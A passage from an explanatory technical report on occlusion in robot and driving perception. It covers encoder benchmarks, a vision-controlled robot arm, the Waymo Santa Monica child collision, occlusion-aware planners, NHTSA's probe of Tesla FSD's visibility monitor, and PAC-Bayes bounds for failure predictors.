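The groups in PoseBench contain different photographs, so they may differ in objects and lighting as well as in occlusion. OccludedPASCAL3D+ avoids most of this problem by adding occluders to existing photographs of vehicles, furniture and other objects. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (Fischer, Sundermeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare the paper's own system, which is built on a DINOv3 encoder, with versions of Orient Anything, a network that estimates orientation from a single image. The table gives the percentage of images for which the estimated orientation was within 30° of the truth.

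| System | No occluder | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orient Anything V1, synthetic training images | 71.0 | 66.9 | 61.3 | 48.0 |
| Orient Anything V1, synthetic and real | 78.4 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 64.5 |
| Orient Anything V2, synthetic and real | 76.5 | 75.0 | 74.0 | 70.6 |
| Fischer and colleagues | 79.8 | 79.5 | 75.4 | 63.0 |

The system with the best result in full view lost 17 points at the heaviest occlusion, while Orient Anything V2 lost 6. Fischer and colleagues point out two differences that make the comparison uneven, though they don't claim that these explain the whole gap. V2 receives images of 518 by 518 pixels, which have about four times as many pixels as the 256 by 256 images their system receives. The versions of Orient Anything trained on real images also learned from a collection that overlaps with the test photographs.

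The two V1 rows show how much the results depend on the training data. The version trained only on synthetic images lost 23 points from full view to the heaviest occlusion, while the version also trained on real images lost 14, although the overlap may account for some of the difference. Fischer and colleagues credit their own system's robustness at moderate occlusion to two things outside the pretrained encoder. They hid random patches of the images during training, and the system computes orientation from many separate pixel matches, discarding those that disagree with the rest.

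They also covered a growing share of each object's bounding box with a single black rectangle. Accuracy fell from 79.8% with no rectangle to 74.8% at 40% coverage and 70.8% at 50%. It then dropped to 44.0% at 70% and 20.4% at 80%. A test that stopped at 40% would have found a loss of five points and missed the much larger drop at higher coverage.

### How an occluder enters the features

All the encoders in PoseBench are transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. When an occluder covers part of the object, the patches there show the occluder instead, and the network processes them like any others.

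The patches then influence each other through a mechanism called attention. In simplified form, each layer adds to the features of patch i the sum

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d).

Here vⱼ is what patch j contributes, and qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the network computes to determine how much patch j matters to patch i. The weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1, so every occluder patch has at least a slight effect on every visible patch of the object. Training can make the occluder's weights very small, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. PoseBench discards patches outside the object only after the encoder has run, so its scores include this effect on the visible patches. A robot usually doesn't have the object's true outline, so it may also use the occluder's patches.

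This matters most when a system averages the patch features over the object's bounding box, which engineers call pooling, and then computes a quantity such as distance from the average with a linear formula. If a fraction f of the patches shows the occluder, the average is

(1 − f)·o + f·c,

where o is the average over the object's visible patches and c the average over the occluder's. Because the formula is linear, its output is mixed in the same proportions. Suppose the object's patches alone would give a distance of 2.0 metres and the occluder's patches alone 0.8 metres. If the occluder covers 40% of the box, the output is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.52 metres. There is nothing at that distance, but 1.52 is a perfectly ordinary value and comes with no sign of error. Ingenuity's software could at least count how few features it had found, while an average contains no such count. This calculation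 follows from the formula and is not a measurement of how DINOv2 behaves.

There is some experimental evidence that an occluder's own pattern reduces accuracy. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) covered parts of car photographs with plain grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble, and used a network built on DINOv2 to identify the type of car. Vegetation and rubble reduced accuracy more than plain grey did at similar coverage. Since grey hides the car just as completely, the additional loss must come from the occluder's appearance. In example images, the regions that most influenced the network were on the visible parts of the car when the occluder was grey, but often on the occluder when it was vegetation or rubble. The task was to identify the car, not locate it, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a robot.

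In the same study, Gijzen and colleagues tested a partial remedy. Before pooling, a program compares each patch's features with those from clean reference images and flags the patches that resemble none of them. The researchers painted the flagged regions grey and chose among several classifiers, each trained for a different amount of occlusion. Compared with ordinary training on occluded images, this raised their summary measure of accuracy across all levels of occlusion by 18.5 points. The patch features can therefore reveal an occluder even though the pooled average does not. However, the method needs unobstructed reference images, and it might flag an unfamiliar kind of object as an occluder.

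### Do better features make a better robot?

None of these tests involves a robot that acts on the result. In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) examined whether a low-compute test of an encoder can predict how well a robot arm performs with it. For each of nine encoders, they trained a single linear layer on the pooled features to predict the state of a simulated scene, including the position, orientation, shape and material of objects, the lighting and the arm's joint angles. They also trained control policies on the same frozen encoders, using 50 demonstrations per task, and measured how often each policy succeeded.

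The encoders whose features predicted the scene better also tended to give better control. The correlation averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 across four simulated settings. Common tests of vision networks predicted control performance much less well. Accuracy at recognising objects in ImageNet correlated with success at 0.59 in one setting and −0.66 in another. The average correlations for depth estimation and segmentation (outlining objects) were close to zero.

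With only nine encoders, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. Dong and colleagues also found a strong correlation between the simulated test and success on a physical arm, but with only five encoders and two tasks. A further experiment is better evidence that information about the scene causes the improvement. Dong and colleagues trained five encoders to predict the scene while learning the control task in one of the simulators, and success rates rose for all five, for example from 64.8% to 71.2% for MAE and from 76.7% to 79.5% for DINOv2.

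The best encoder also varied with the setting. DINOv2 did well in realistic household scenes but poorly in a simulator with cartoon-like graphics. This is one reason not to choose an encoder from PoseBench alone. Another is the result for orientation, the only quantity that PoseBench tests. Dong and colleagues compared each encoder with those that the test ranked in the wrong order relative to it, took the largest difference in success rate, and averaged these differences across encoders. With orientation as the only test, the average was 3 percentage points for one simulated robot and 10 for another.

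Their main experiments did not vary occlusion, so it is still a guess that an encoder with a better occlusion curve would give better control when objects are hidden. A controller with a proved guarantee, such as one that uses DINOv2 features, also needs a bound on the error, which a ranking of encoders does not provide.

### A robot arm partly hidden from its camera

*Utilizing Inpainting for Keypoint Detection for Vision-Based Control of Robotic Manipulators* (Chatterjee, Mullur and colleagues, 2026) directly measured control under occlusion, though with a convolutional network, ResNet-50, rather than a transformer. The network locates five points along a robot arm in images from a fixed camera. The controller moves three joints until the points match their positions in a goal image, without using the arm's joint sensors. It is certainty-equivalent, meaning it treats the detected positions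 as correct.

When something blocks the view, another network repaints the hidden parts of the arm before the detector runs. A Kalman filter then smooths the positions and fills in missing ones. Chatterjee and colleagues tuned the controller for each condition and did eight runs in each.

| | No occlusion | Small occlusion | Large occlusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settling time (seconds) | 15.0 ± 7.2 | 19.7 ± 5.9 | 24.1 ± 11.5 |
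| Overshoot (%) | 2.3 ± 1.0 | 4.1 ± 2.1 | 11.4 ± 9.9 |

The arm reached its goal in all eight runs, but eight runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. The fivefold increase in overshoot is a more useful warning, because an arm that swings past its target can hit something even if it then settles in the right place.

In recordings of the occluded arm, the detector without repainting or filtering found only 73% of the points, but with an average error of 1.5 pixels. Adding the filter gave every point a position, but 22% of the positions were wrong by more than 10 pixels. Repainting the arm first reduced this to 5%. Filling the gaps keeps the controller running but removes the most obvious sign that a point is hidden. Unless the system reports which positions it filled in, the controller can't slow down or stop in response.

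These tests all used the black backdrop from training. Chatterjee and colleagues then moved the arm to a cluttered laboratory without retraining the networks. With the arm in full view, the average error was about 5 pixels, and the arm reached its goal in all five control runs. With the arm partly hidden in the same laboratory, the average error was 26.6 pixels without repainting and 26.0 with it, and in both cases 31% of the points were off by more than 10 pixels. Two detectors trained on occluded images had somewhat lower average errors, but about 70% of their points were off by more than 10 pixels. Chatterjee and colleagues did not report any control runs with the arm partly hidden in the cluttered laboratory. Tests that varied occlusion and background only one at a time would have missed these errors.

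## Waymo's Santa Monica collision and driving past blocked views

In most of the occlusion tests above, part of the object was still visible to the camera. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road from behind a stopped SUV. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

### Drop-off time on 24th Street

The fullest public account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 on a clear, dry morning, the empty taxi had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school. It turned left at a stop sign and drove north on 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, on the side facing away from the taxi, and hurried across the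 road between that vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The taxi hit her near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, gives a slightly different account in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). NHTSA says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. In both accounts, an SUV was between her and the taxi.

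According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and the car braked hard from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB also gives 17 mph as the travelling speed but has not published an impact speed.

The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The local news site Santa Monica Next argues in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the taxi was therefore probably speeding moments before the crash. This doesn't follow from the published figures, because a car leaving the slower zone at exactly 15 mph reaches 17 mph within about 4 metres at a gentle acceleration of 1.5 m/s². The NTSB has not said how fast the taxi was going inside the 15-mph zone.

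### PE26001

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26001 on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. The agency is mainly investigating whether the taxi exercised appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, with children around. It is also examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and near school zones, whether they keep to the speed limits there, and what the taxi did after the impact.

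The agency later sent Waymo detailed questions about how often each car had driven through a school zone, how the cars detect and classify children and groups of children, and what the cameras recorded in the 30 seconds before contact. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions but not the answers.

Neither federal agency appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB was still working on the probable cause when it published its March report. A Reuters report of 9 November 2026, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions the Santa Monica probe but gives no outcome. It is mainly about a separate NHTSA inquiry into whether a software fix stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights.

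### Would a human driver have done worse?

Waymo says its peer-reviewed model shows that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The model appears to be the one in Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents a driver who is never tired or distracted and whose response time depends on when the situation becomes surprising and how quickly it develops. In simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the modeled driver avoided 62.5% of collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

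Waymo's estimate that a human driver would have hit the girl at 14 mph, rather than 6 mph, is plausible. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s² from 17 mph, the one that hits her at 6 mph starts braking about a quarter of a second earlier, and a computer could well react that much faster. However, Waymo's statement doesn't give the distance at which the girl became visible or the response time it assumed for the human, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

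In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated-vehicle safety, objects to the comparison itself. He points out that such a model starts when the conflict becomes visible, so it leaves out whether the car should already have been going more slowly. He would compare the robotaxi with a careful and competent driver who adapts to the risks of a school drop-off. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records, and that a careful driver might have taken another route.

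Waymo's own research supports part of this. The 2022 article also describes an earlier study in which the software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without an urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. It is unknown whether the car in Santa Monica slowed for the children. It was driving 8 mph below the limit, but that may have been because it was still speeding up after a recent turn at a stop sign. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco also criticised the company's transparency in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. But he noted that Waymo's cars obey school-zone limits that many people ignore, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more.

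### Partly hidden and fully hidden

Separating two kinds of occlusion makes the dispute easier to follow. When a child is partly visible, the image contains some evidence of her, but a detector can misinterpret it, much as the encoders in the previous section misjudged the orientation of partly hidden objects. Better training data or a better network can reduce such errors. If the child is completely hidden, the image contains no evidence of her, so even a perfect detector would correctly report nothing. Whether the car can avoid her then depends on its speed and position on the road when she appears.

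If Waymo's account is correct, its detector worked properly in Santa Monica, and a better one would have made little difference. A lower speed would have left more room to brake and might have given the girl time to get past, as she was nearly clear of the car when it hit her.

A person 0.4 metres wide running at 2.8 m/s takes about 0.14 seconds to emerge fully from behind an obstruction. In that time, a car at 17 mph travels about a metre. If the detector needs to see most of the body, or needs several frames before it reports a person, the delay adds to the car's reaction time.

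### How fast is slow enough?

Suppose a planner places an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of the blocked area, where she could step into the car's path. Let d be the distance from the front bumper to the point where she would enter that path, measured when she first becomes visible. The car travels at speed v, takes a time t to react and then brakes at a constant rate a. It stops in time if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

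The first term is the distance covered before braking begins and the second is the braking distance. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2ad).

For d = 4 metres, t = 0.2 seconds and a = 8 m/s² (hard braking on a dry road), this is −1.6 + √66.56, or about 6.6 m/s (just under 15 mph). These numbers are illustrative and are not a reconstruction of the Santa Monica collision, for which the visible distance is not public.

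The next table shows how fast the car would be going when it reached the pedestrian's path, for the quick reaction above and for a slower one. It assumes the same 4 metres and the same braking.

| Approach speed | Reaction 0.2 s | Reaction 0.5 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 mph | stops | stops |
| 12 mph | stops | 6 mph |
| 17 mph | 9.5 mph | 16.5 mph |
| 20 mph | 15 mph | 20 mph |
| 25 mph | 22 mph | 25 mph |

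Waymo and Koopman both have a point. At an approach speed of 17 mph, the driver who reacts faster hits the pedestrian at 9.5 mph instead of 16.5 mph, which is a benefit. But the driver who reacts more slowly avoids her altogether by approaching at 10 mph. Small differences in approach speed matter a great deal near the highest speed at which a driver can still stop in time, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

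The safe speed is also sensitive to detection time and braking rate. If the detector takes an extra 0.3 seconds to recognise a half-visible child, the safe speed falls from just under 15 mph to 11 mph. A slippery road that halves the braking rate has almost the same effect.

The car's sideways position affects d. If a person stands 1 metre beyond the far end of a parked van and 1 metre back from its road side, a sensor passing 2 metres to the side of the van first sees her 2 metres before it reaches the van's far end. A sensor passing 3 metres to the side sees her 3 metres before. In general, for a person x metres beyond the end and p metres back, a sensor w metres to the side first sees her x·w/p metres before the end. In this example, moving a metre further from the van gives a metre more warning, which would raise the safe speed in the 4-metre case to nearly 17 mph. The person also has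 further to run before she reaches the car's path. Some robot controllers steer away from blocked areas for similar reasons.

### Keeping track of people nobody can see

The formula covers one hidden pedestrian at one edge, but a street has many edges, and what is hidden changes as the car moves. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes a planner that handles this with reachable sets. A reachable set contains every position and speed that a road user could have after a given time, within assumed limits on how they move. Three earlier Waymo collisions, from 2023 and 2024, partly motivated the work. They involved a car hidden by a bus, a cyclist hidden by a delivery truck and a turning car hidden by an SUV, and only minor injuries were reported.

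In each planning cycle the software updates the set of possible hidden road users:

1. It starts from everyone who is visible and everyone who might be hidden.
2. It works out every state they could reach by the end of the cycle.
3. It removes the states that would be in view, since the sensors will show whether anyone is there.
4. It keeps the rest as the new hidden set.

If a pedestrian can run at 2.8 m/s, the area she could occupy grows by 0.56 metres in every direction during each 0.2-second cycle. If the sensors saw that a gap between parked cars was empty one second ago, it can therefore contain a runner now only if she came from a hidden place within 2.8 metres. A simpler planner that treats everything out of view as possibly occupied would not use the earlier observation that the gap was empty.

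The resulting guarantee covers collisions only with hidden road users who follow the rules assumed for them. Whether it covers a child who runs across the street in the middle of a block depends on what the engineers wrote into the model. Nyberg and colleagues also assume that the car detects and tracks every visible object correctly, so their proof addresses full occlusion but not partial occlusion. If the detector misses a child partly hidden by a van, the planner will treat the visible area as empty and remove her from the set of possible hidden road users.

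### A pedestrian behind every parked car

A car that is ready for someone to be behind every vehicle has to drive slowly. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes one such cautious rule, written to provide examples of good driving for neural networks that turn images and text into driving actions. Before reaching a vehicle that blocks the view, the car slows to 4 m/s (9 mph), decelerating at 2 m/s². If a pedestrian appears, the car reacts after half a second and brakes at up to 8 m/s². If nobody appears, it continues past the danger point at 4 m/s and then accelerates at 1.5 m/s².

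At 4 m/s this car can stop in 3 metres. If it normally drives at 25 mph and holds the low speed for 6 metres, the rule adds about 3.7 seconds per blocked view. Along 200 metres of closely parked cars, it has no room to speed up between them, so the stretch takes 50 seconds instead of 18.

Each emergence scene in that paper has a twin in which no pedestrian appears. Under the rule, the car drives the same way in both until the moment of emergence, because it cannot tell them apart before then. The twin exposes a network that has learned to stop at every parked van, which would look safe if every test scene contained a pedestrian.

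Contingency planning is a more flexible way to limit caution. The car prepares several continuations of the same first move. The planner of Nyberg and colleagues evaluates an optimistic continuation, in which visible traffic behaves as expected and nobody emerges, alongside a conservative one in which somebody might. The car can follow the optimistic plan as long as a safe response remains available, so it doesn't have to stop for a pedestrian who may not exist or crawl along the whole street. In the 4-metre example, a car at 25 mph could hold its speed until about 20 metres before the critical point, then slow gently, at 2 m/s², to the safe speed.

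Planning this way also reduces sudden interventions by the safety filter, a separate component in many designs that checks the plan and overrides it when it becomes dangerous. If the planner doesn't account for the filter, the car may approach a blocked view too fast and then brake sharply, even when the street is empty. Nyberg and colleagues report that in a simulated scenario with a blocked view, their planner drove efficiently and guaranteed collision avoidance. It controls only the car's speed, so it doesn't move the car sideways to see more, although they say the method could be extended to do so.

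Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a related method in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*. They compute where hypothetical hidden vehicles could go and derive speed limits from that. The planner then optimises two paths together, one that makes progress and one to fall back on. They tested it in simulation and with real vehicles at intersections with blocked views, which is stronger evidence of practicality than simulation alone. But the hidden road users in their model are vehicles, which mostly stay in lanes, whereas a child can come out of any gap. Success at an intersection is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a street outside a school.

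A car can also be more cautious where it remembers seeing a road user. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) presents a learned driving system that keeps track of road users after something blocks the view of them. In one example, another system, SparseDrive, stopped tracking a road user once another vehicle hid them, and planned a path that crossed the road user's later path. BeyondSight kept an estimate of the hidden road user and left more room. Papais also evaluated it on 600 samples in which a hidden road user's future path came within 12 metres of the car's plan over four seconds, and concluded that this kind of memory helps most when the hidden road user still matters to the plan. Such an estimate carries no guarantee and requires an earlier sighting. Nothing published about Santa Monica indicates that the taxi's cameras saw the girl before she came out from behind the Suburban.

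None of this determines how cautious a car should be on a particular street. A reachable set includes what could happen but not how likely it is, so with the same settings, a car relying on it is as cautious about a gap between parked cars outside a school at 8:30 a.m. as about one on an industrial estate at midnight. Koopman's careful driver would treat the two differently. Engineers can approximate that driver by assuming faster pedestrians or requiring a larger margin near schools, but the car then has to know where the schools are and when children arrive, which is part of what NHTSA has asked Waymo to explain.

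## Tesla's reduced-visibility crashes and the detection of failing perception

If Waymo's account is correct, its taxi detected the girl as soon as any part of her was visible. By contrast, NHTSA is investigating crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in which glare, fog or dust degraded the cameras' view and the driver got no warning or got it too late to act.

FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must stay attentive and take over when necessary. Even when drivers notice fog or a low sun, they can't tell how much of the road the software can still interpret. Tesla therefore added a runtime monitor, a component that watches a running system and raises an alarm when the system's output should not be trusted. NHTSA calls this monitor the degradation detection system.

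### From four crash reports to an engineering analysis

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 because of four reported crashes. Its first questions, in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), focused on whether FSD could drive adequately in reduced visibility. By 18 March 2026, when NHTSA upgraded the case to engineering analysis EA26002, it had identified nine crashes and was focusing on the allegation that FSD's monitor fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million at the start, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

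One of the nine crashes was fatal. The agency's table also lists one injured person, but FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, mentions two other crashes with injuries and six further incidents under review.

*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed additional crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These concerns are based on the available crash data, and NHTSA has not so far found that FSD has a defect. An engineering analysis can end with or without a recall.

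Tesla introduced the monitor in 2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though "affected" could mean either an earlier alert or an avoided collision. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars.

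Nine crashes are too few to estimate how often the monitor fails, and the count is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

### Seconds between a blocked view and an alert

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 further questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows how closely a regulator can examine a runtime monitor. For every condition that makes FSD hand control back to the driver, NHTSA wants to know the time

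- from the moment the obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it,
- from recognition until the system decides to continue or disengage,
- from recognition until it alerts the driver, and
- from the alert until it disengages.

It also asks what braking or steering the car does at the handover, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) towards a stationary vehicle that FSD has not detected. After an alert, the driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, and the car then slows at 7.5 m/s². It covers 75 metres before braking starts and another 60 metres before it stops. The alert must therefore come at least 135 metres before the obstacle, which is 4.5 seconds away at 30 m/s.

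| Alert before the car would reach the obstacle | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- |
| 4.5 s | stops in time |
| 4 s | 15 m/s (34 mph) |
| 3 s | 26 m/s (58 mph) |
| 2 s | 30 m/s (67 mph) |
| 1 s | 30 m/s (67 mph) |

If glare begins 7 seconds before the car reaches the obstacle, the system has at most 2.5 seconds to recognise the problem and alert the driver. An alert in the last two seconds comes too late to help this driver, although the car would still log a warning. In fog, the alert has to come even earlier. If the driver can't see 135 metres ahead either, taking over helps only if they slow down before the obstacle appears.

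In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks for the evidence behind that decision. It also asks what confidence value triggers each alert and whether the driver can dismiss it. For two updates, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, it asks how many training examples contained fog, glare or dust, and how often the alarms were right and wrong.

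NHTSA also wants the background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency says appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive, but the document is not public. Radar is generally a useful check on cameras because sun glare does not affect it and fog affects it much less.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that the agency extended the deadline for some of them. The public may never see the measured intervals, because Tesla requested confidential treatment for its answers in the earlier stage, arguing that their release would cause substantial competitive harm. The analysis was still open in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

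The same article describes a crash on 13 October in which a Tesla struck a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, and the crash isn't one of the nine. Still, a sleeping driver would need far longer than 2.5 seconds to respond. NHTSA has also asked Tesla about its public statements, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Such statements could make drivers less ready to intervene. Tesla began to release FSD version 15 in November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, which list driver monitoring that works better with hats and sunglasses but is less strict in the faster driving profiles.

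### Missed alarms and false alarms

The basic measures of a monitor compare its alarms with what happened, which Farid and colleagues do for whole runs. The missed-alarm, or false-negative, rate is the share of failed runs in which the monitor raised no alarm before the failure. The false-alarm, or false-positive, rate is the share of runs with an alarm among those in which the robot would have succeeded.

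Lead time is the interval between the first alarm and the failure. The definition above counts an alarm a tenth of a second before the crash as a success. A stricter definition sets a minimum lead time, such as the 4.5 seconds in the example, and counts any later alarm as a miss. The choice of definition can completely change a monitor's score. Under the stricter one, several of the alerts in the crashes NHTSA examined would probably count as misses.

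Because failures are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can give far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that one drive in 10,000 would end in a failure, and that a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of other drives. In a million drives it gives 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, or about 111 false alarms for each correct one. Drivers will learn to ignore such an alarm. If the monitor brakes instead of alerting the driver, the car will often brake for no apparent reason. On the day it sent Tesla the questions, NHTSA closed a 2022 evaluation of unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That deceleration may not have come from a visibility monitor, but braking on false alarms could feel much the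 same to a driver.

Engineers can usually reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but this leads to more missed alarms or less lead time. NHTSA asks Tesla what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the braking they cause, and how those changes affected the rate of missed detections.

### What a monitor can measure

The simplest monitors check the image itself. Glare drives pixels to their maximum value, so a program can count them. No later processing can recover a brightness difference that the sensor did not record, so what Tesla's photon counting can achieve depends on how much of the loss occurs in the sensor and how much in later processing. Fog reduces contrast with distance. If V is the distance at which 5% of the original contrast C₀ remains, the contrast at distance d is about

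C₀ · exp(−3d/V).

In fog with V = 150 metres, a car 15 metres ahead keeps 74% of its contrast, while one 135 metres ahead keeps only 7%. The average contrast over the whole image could look acceptable because most of the image shows nearby road. The check should focus on the part of the image where the car is about to drive. The same applies to glare, which may cover only a small area that contains the vehicle ahead.

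Novelty detection measures how far an image is from the training data. A typical method stores the encoder's features for many training images and raises an alarm when a new image's features are too far from all of them. This can flag a strange object or a failed lens. However, as Farid and colleagues point out, an unusual environment may be harmless. The detector can also miss dangerous conditions that are familiar. NHTSA describes the conditions in the Tesla crashes as common, and a large collection of driving images surely contains many sunsets, so a novelty detector may not flag a blinding one.

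Disagreement among separately trained networks, or among repeated runs of one network with parts switched off at random (Monte Carlo dropout), may also indicate that perception is failing. This method needs no examples of failure, but it misses errors that the networks share. It would have given little warning about the depth networks that all placed printed boards too close.

A fourth option is to train a network on past runs with known outcomes, so that it learns which images or internal features tend to precede a failure. Such a network predicts failure directly, but it needs enough failures to train on. All these monitors end in a yes-or-no decision, whereas a planner can also use uncertainty as a continuous value, for example to slow down gradually as uncertainty rises.

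### A failure predictor with guaranteed error rates

Farid and colleagues trained a failure predictor on past runs and proved limits on how often it would be wrong. In their main experiment, a drone's control policy picks one of several pre-recorded manoeuvres from a depth image. The failure predictor, a separate network, receives 20 images a second and uses the last four to predict whether the flight will end in a collision. If it predicts a collision, the drone stops and lands. Stopping takes about half a second, so the prediction must come at least 10 images before the collision.

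For the proof, the engineers draw N environments independently from some unknown source, run the policy in each and record whether the predictor was right. PAC-Bayes theory does not evaluate a single network. It evaluates a probability distribution over networks, in which every parameter has a mean and a spread, and the robot uses a network drawn at random from it. The engineers must choose one such distribution, the prior, before they see the N environments. Training on them produces a second distribution, the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the N environments,

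expected error rate ≤ training error rate + √[ (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved the posterior from the prior. The penalty is therefore large if the predictor had to change a lot to fit the data, which is when a low training error is least trustworthy. Farid and colleagues kept KL small by training the prior on a separate set of 10,000 environments and using another 10,000 for the bound. For example, if N = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and KL = 10, the penalty is 3.2 percentage points. With only 100 environments, it would be 30 points.

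The experiments used two settings. One had randomly placed obstacles, and the other added obstacles behind those, where the drone could not see them from its starting point.

| | Random obstacles | Additional hidden obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions without the predictor, simulated | 25.3% | 51.4% |
| Guaranteed limit on wrong predictions | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Wrong predictions, simulated | 10.1% | 12.5% |
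| Wrong predictions, real drone | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The limits are close to the measured error rates, which is unusual for a guarantee about neural networks. The policy chose its manoeuvre from the first image alone, but the predictor kept receiving new images as the drone moved, so it could help with hidden obstacles.

All three of the predictor's errors on the real drone were false alarms, which Farid and colleagues established by repeating each interrupted flight without the predictor. The predictor raised an alarm on all 11 flights that would have ended in a collision, but with so few flights, the missed-alarm rate could still be as high as 24% at the 95% confidence level. With hidden obstacles, the predictor also stopped two of the six flights that would have succeeded.

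The limit on wrong predictions provides less assurance than it appears to because it counts missed failures and false alarms together. With random obstacles, a predictor that never raised an alarm would be wrong in 25.3% of flights. A limit of 12.8% would still allow a predictor to miss half of all collisions, provided it never raised a false alarm. The problem gets worse as failures become rarer. In a toy example that Farid and colleagues analyse, one run in eight fails, and the predictor with the lowest overall error never predicts a failure.

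They therefore derive a second bound on a weighted sum of the two rates,

(1 − λ) · missed-alarm rate + λ · false-alarm rate,

where the engineer chooses λ. Setting λ to 0 gives a guarantee about missed alarms alone, and setting it to 1 gives one about false alarms. The penalty now depends mainly on how many examples of the rarer outcome the data contain. If p is a lower bound on the share of runs with that outcome, one part of the penalty is

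(5/3) · √[ (1 − p) · ln(2/δ) / (N·p) ].

For δ = 0.01 and p = 0.25, 10,000 environments make this part about 0.07. If only one run in 1,000 fails, the same 10,000 environments contain about ten failures and this part alone is 1.2, so the limit is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing this part to 0.1 takes about 1,500 failures, whatever the total number of runs. Nobody can collect that many crashes on public roads for this purpose, so such a guarantee for cars would have to rest on simulated failures or on milder events such as hard braking.

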